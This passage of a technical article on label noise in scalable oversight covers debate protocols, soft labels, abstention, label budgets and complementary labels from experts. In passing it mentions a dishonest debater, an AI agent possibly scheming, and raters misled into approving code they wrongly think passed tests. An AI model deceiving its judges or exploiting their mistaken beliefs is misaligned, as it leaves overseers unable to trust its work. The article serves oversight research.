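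A small label margin slows learning, but without a stable argument, Alice may lose even though she is right and knows it, so the protocol rejects correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protection against false arguments doesn't need stability. An honest Bob can still limit a dishonest Alice's average reward, using not much more computing power than she does. Weak stability also increases the number of debates needed for training. With d rounds, getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, which for five rounds is about 1,000 if ρ is 4 and ten billion if ρ is 100.

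Neither condition establishes whether the judges are right. The theorem assumes that the human answer in the last round is correct, so a judge who is wrong about that question undermines it, just as a mistaken majority undermines a wide label margin. The theorem also applies only on average. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that such protocols guarantee honesty in most cases, and only if training has come close enough to its equilibrium. It lists how to keep the error rate that low once the system is in use as an open problem.

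This kind of debate is a poor fit for task A, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker. Task C looks more promising, because a safety verdict usually rests on many imperfect pieces of evidence and shouldn't depend on any one of them. However, the protocol assumes there is already a rule for drawing the conclusion from the smaller claims. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate will work on hard-to-supervise tasks because nobody has a good way to combine correlated evidence. A rule that counts ten safety tests with one shared flaw as ten separate findings can be stable and still give the wrong verdict.

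## Decide what to do when a condition fails

Labels that fail one of the conditions can still be useful, but the remedy depends on which one they fail. For example, a method that handles disagreement among judges well doesn't help when the judges agree on a wrong answer.

### The judges are closely divided

The simplest response to many near-ties is to accept the slower agnostic rate. This requires no new assumptions but can take far more labels. In the earlier comparison, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 took 10 million labels instead of 400,000.

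A developer can also train on soft labels, which record how the judges split, instead of on one answer per item. If seven of ten judges say yes, the soft label is 0.7, while the majority label is 1. The learner then predicts the split, much as distributional reward models do for preferences.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 50 labels each. They trained small networks on 8,000 of the images and tested them on the other 2,000. Their main score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to a randomly chosen annotator's label. Lower is better, and a network that perfectly predicted how annotators split on each image would score about 0.15.

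| Training labels | Score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 7.0 points |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% | 1.9 points |
| One vote, drawn afresh on each pass through the data | 0.505 | 87.0% | 1.9 points |

Soft labels made the networks' confidence much more accurate but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Repeated labels are therefore worth collecting for this purpose mainly when the developer uses the predicted probabilities, for example to decide which items a person should review.

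Drawing a fresh vote on each pass gives the same average penalty as a soft label, so similar results are expected. It may work better when votes are scarce. With five votes per image, it scored 0.560 and soft labels scored 0.586. Methods that used individual votes beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons of this kind, but no difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence also comes from only one image dataset and one type of network.

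Soft labels don't correct errors that labelers share. On the Reno question, a learner that perfectly predicted the split among labelers would give the right answer a probability of 0.2.

### Letting the learner abstain

Suppose a developer has 1,000 items. Judges split 95/5 on 600 of them, 80/20 on 200 and 55/45 on the other 200. If each item gets one fresh label, a classifier that always predicts the majority answer will disagree with about 160 of those labels, and about 90 of the disagreements will come from the 55/45 items. The developer could let the classifier abstain on divided items, with a penalty for abstaining that is measured in errors. The penalty might represent a specialist's time or a delayed decision.

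| Items on which the learner abstains | Error rate on the rest | Total cost if an abstention costs 0.4 errors | Total cost if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 160 | 160 |
| The 55/45 items | 8.75% | 150 | 90 |
| The 55/45 and 80/20 items | 5% | 190 | 70 |

If abstaining incurs a loss of 1/2 − p, the rule that minimizes expected loss is to abstain whenever the label margin is below p. When that loss is 0.4, p is 0.1, so only the 55/45 items have margins small enough for abstention.

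The learner doesn't know the margins, but Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, found a way round this:

1. Use half the labels to find the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them, and keep every other classifier that does almost as well.
2. Pair the best classifier with each of the others. A pair answers where its two members agree and abstains where they don't.
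3. Use the other half of the labels to choose the pair with the lowest total cost.

They proved that the chosen pair's average cost exceeds the error rate of the best classifier in the class by at most about

d · ln(n/d) / (n·p)

where n is the number of labels and d is the VC dimension. The proof needs no condition on the label margin, and the class doesn't have to contain the majority classifier. With d = 1,000 and p = 0.1, getting within 0.001 takes about 117 million labels if we ignore constants, compared with a billion at the agnostic rate. For a target of 0.01, the logarithm uses up most of the saving (9 million against 10 million).

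Someone still has to decide the items on which the learner abstains. Abstention can also slow later learning because, as UK AISI points out, it removes a model's answers to difficult inputs from training. It is an open problem how to let a model abstain on unsafe items while its overseer still learns as much as possible. Abstention also misses confident mistakes. In the division example, judges split 80/20 in favour of invalid steps, so a learner with p = 0.1 would give the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

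### How to spend 10,000 labels

When judges are closely divided, a developer may want to collect several labels per item so that a majority vote can remove some of the noise, but this leaves fewer labels for new items.

Suppose the developer wants to know which of two classifiers is better. They disagree on 10% of items, made up of 5.5% where the better one is right and 4.5% where the worse one is right. Each label is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

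| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the majority label | Equivalent number of perfect labels | Chance of choosing the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 70% | 1,600 | 90% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 78% | 1,075 | 85% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 84% | 910 | 83% |
| 25 | 400 | 98% | 370 | 73% |

The fourth column applies the earlier correction for random noise, multiplying the number of items by (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the error rate of the majority label.

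Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for comparing two classifiers once the budget is large enough. The rough argument is that using m labels per item leaves fewer items for the same budget, so the measured gap between the classifiers has to be more than √m times as large to make up for it. With three labels per item, the gap has to be more than 1.73 times as large, but a majority vote can enlarge it by at most 1.5 times.

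The theorem assumes that labels are right more often than not on every item. Its conclusion can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if new items are expensive. In the example, getting three labels per item is better once obtaining an item costs about as much as one label. For task C, where each item is a large file of safety evidence, labelling each file several times is clearly better.

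For training, the evidence is mixed on whether to label more examples once or fewer examples repeatedly. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once if the annotators are good enough. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller added noise to a set of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more valuable as the noise increased. Dorner and Hardt cite results in which repeated labels helped some decision trees, but single labels worked better for fine-tuning language models.

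Collecting one label per item is a poor choice if the developer cares about how people split on each item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated one model that matched the human split on each item and one that departed from it. They varied the number of items and the labels per item, using response patterns fitted to five real datasets. The smallest budget that reliably distinguished the models almost always included more than ten labels per item. For every dataset, that budget was at most 1,000 labels in total on at least one measure, but the best mix of items and labels per item depended on the measure. Measures that compare whole distributions gained most from extra labels per item.

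A sensible compromise for task B is to label 8,000 pairs once and another 1,000 twice. The developer gets a tenth fewer pairs than if every pair were labeled once, but can check for near-ties. If the two labels disagree on 10% of the pairs labeled twice, then, ignoring sampling error, at most about 21% of pairs have a label margin of 0.1 or less.

### People want different answers

When the target is contested, the easiest remedy is to name the population whose judgement counts and sample from it. This can still require recruiting many raters. For D3code, one of the datasets that Pandita and colleagues used, 4,309 raters from 21 countries, balanced by gender and age, judged whether 4,554 items were offensive. Naming a population gives the majority answer a clear meaning, but people in the minority still get an answer they reject.

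A per-annotator model keeps annotators' views separate by taking an item and an annotator as input and predicting that person's label. The developer can then combine the predictions for whichever people matter in a given case.

Separating labels by group can help a lot. In the earlier example, where two groups split 90/10 in opposite directions, the pooled labels are coin flips, so a learner can't learn anything from them. Within each group, the label margin is 0.4, and the Massart formula gives about 250,000 labels for an excess risk of 0.01 with d = 1,000.

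Modelling every individual separately is harder, since 10,000 labels from 500 people are only 20 each. The model has to share most of what it learns between people, which works only if their judgements have a good deal in common. Developers must also keep a record of who gave each label. The model will predict a person's mistakes as readily as their values, so if Tom mislabels sarcastic comments because he takes them literally, a good model of Tom will predict those wrong labels.

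The system can also report several answers. If a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to help a terminally ill parent die, the chatbot can describe the main positions and the reasons for each. Theorists have begun to study "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may predict more than one label, but UK AISI lists extending the idea to deep networks as an open question. Reporting several answers doesn't help a moderation system that must either remove a post or leave it up. It can also make an error look like a respectable opinion, so the developer should settle factual disputes first.

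### The judges share an error

Since more labels from the same pool don't help here, the developer needs different information, which usually costs more per label.

**Better-informed judges** are the obvious choice, but whether to pay for them depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares cheap labels from a small language model with high-quality labels that cost ten times as much. In its main example, the best purchase was only cheap labels with a budget of up to $64, a mixture with $256 to $512, and only high-quality labels with $1,024 or more. With a small budget, the learner needs quantity. Once it has learned what it can from cheap labels, more of them add little.

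High-quality labels for task C are not available to buy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges carefully, having AI agents flag their important decisions, and using structured deliberation. They expect these measures to fall short because human judgement has limits that no interface can remove.

A developer might instead correct for what the judges misunderstood. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believed an AI system had done when they rated it. Suppose a rater approves a program because she wrongly thinks it passed every test. Her rating is then evidence that she values programs that pass, not that she values this one. As with flip rates, the correction may need information that the ratings alone don't provide. Lang and Forré work out when the evaluators' values remain ambiguous.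 They also suggest using an AI model's internal representations to imitate evaluators' beliefs, but this proposal is preliminary.

**Splitting the question** into easier parts can help when most people make the same mistake. For example, most people wrongly think Los Angeles is farther west than Reno, but they could look up the two longitudes and compare them. Reno is at about 120° west and Los Angeles at about 118° west. Each step is easy, and different people will rarely make the same mistake, so a vote can correct the errors that remain.

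Splitting a question into parts helps only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. If a conclusion needs ten correct answers and judges get each one right 95% of the time, independently, all ten are right only 60% of the time. A judge who is right 80% of the time on the whole question does better. Majority voting can raise the 95%, but only on parts where most judges are right.

Safety evidence may be hard to split into parts that people can judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. This is only one part of a safety assessment, but experts may disagree about it or make the same mistake, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Debate has the same limitation when it ends on such a question. Splitting still helps if people judge the parts better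 than the whole, but we don't know whether they do in alignment research.

### Partial labels from narrow experts

Sometimes nobody can give the right answer, but experts can rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. The option that an expert rules out is called a complementary label.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such labels. Each question has K possible answers, each with its own expert. The developer picks an expert at random and asks, "Is the answer in your field?" A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary one.

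Let A be the system's accuracy, and let q̂ be the share of complementary labels on which the system avoided the option that the expert ruled out. A correct system always avoids it. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the developer chose the expert at random. So the system hits a ruled-out option with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1), and the estimate of A is

(K − 1) · q̂ − (K − 2)

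With four options and q̂ = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) · n complementary ones, or about 3.9n in this example. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71n.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, mostly with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The first two estimates in the table use equal numbers of labels. The combined estimate adds K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary one and gives more weight to the more precise source. The ranges are standard errors.

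| Benchmark | Accuracy on the full set | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

Combining the labels made the estimates more stable, though not always closer to the full-set figure. On 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, complementary labels alone gave an estimate of 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points, which is too imprecise to be useful.

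The estimates can also guide improvement. Yin and colleagues used them to steer two programs that search for better ways to organise a language model's work. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported the better result.

The researchers in these experiments generated the labels from known answers instead of asking specialists, so every "no" was correct. Real experts will sometimes reject a case that belongs to them, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. If 2% of complementary labels rule out the right answer, a system with a true accuracy of 70% appears to score 66% with four options and 50% with sixteen.

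The method also requires a list of options that includes the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, ruling out one option is the same as giving the answer, so it is no easier. A developer would have to recast task C, perhaps by listing possible explanations for a worrying test result and asking a specialist about each. If the list omits the true explanation, the estimate would be meaningless even if every specialist answered correctly.

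### Proxy tasks with known answers

A developer can also train or test a system on an easier task whose answers are known, and hope that the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which the developer wants an AI agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but trains it to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests instead. The easier task has reliable labels and may well meet the noise conditions.

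But the guarantee then covers only the proxy. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. A similar problem arises with filters such as Trust Functions when the answers used to train them come from a different task.

Checking that a proxy is valid means comparing it with performance on the real task, which nobody can judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict that performance without measuring it, or they could find a better way to judge the real task. A developer who already had a better way to judge the real task would need the proxy much less.

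### A checklist before citing a guarantee

A developer who wants to rely on a learning guarantee should have this evidence:

1. A written definition of a correct label, including whose judgement counts, which the developer fixed before collecting votes.
2. Flip rates for each important type of item, from a random sample with trustworthy answers. If the majority is wrong on a share ε of items, a flexible learner's guarantee is an error of about ε, not zero.
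3. For a fast rate, evidence that near-ties are rare and that the learner's class contains a good classifier. Without both, use the agnostic rate, which promises only to approach the best classifier in the class.
4. Repeated, independent labels on items like those the system will face. Two per item put an upper limit on near-ties, and about 100 per item can pick out most of those closer than 60/40.
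5. For preference data, a check that one reward per reply can reproduce raters' choices on sets of three or more replies, and that a pooled majority isn't hiding opposed groups.
6. A test for shared errors that includes items on which judges agree. If the labels will train a system, repeat the test on its highest-rated outputs during and after training.
7. For labels from a weaker model or an assisted judge, error rates on checked items from the same task, including cases where the AI's advice was wrong.
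8. After any remedy, a new check of whatever it changed, such as the items the learner skipped, the answers to the sub-questions or the options that experts ruled out.
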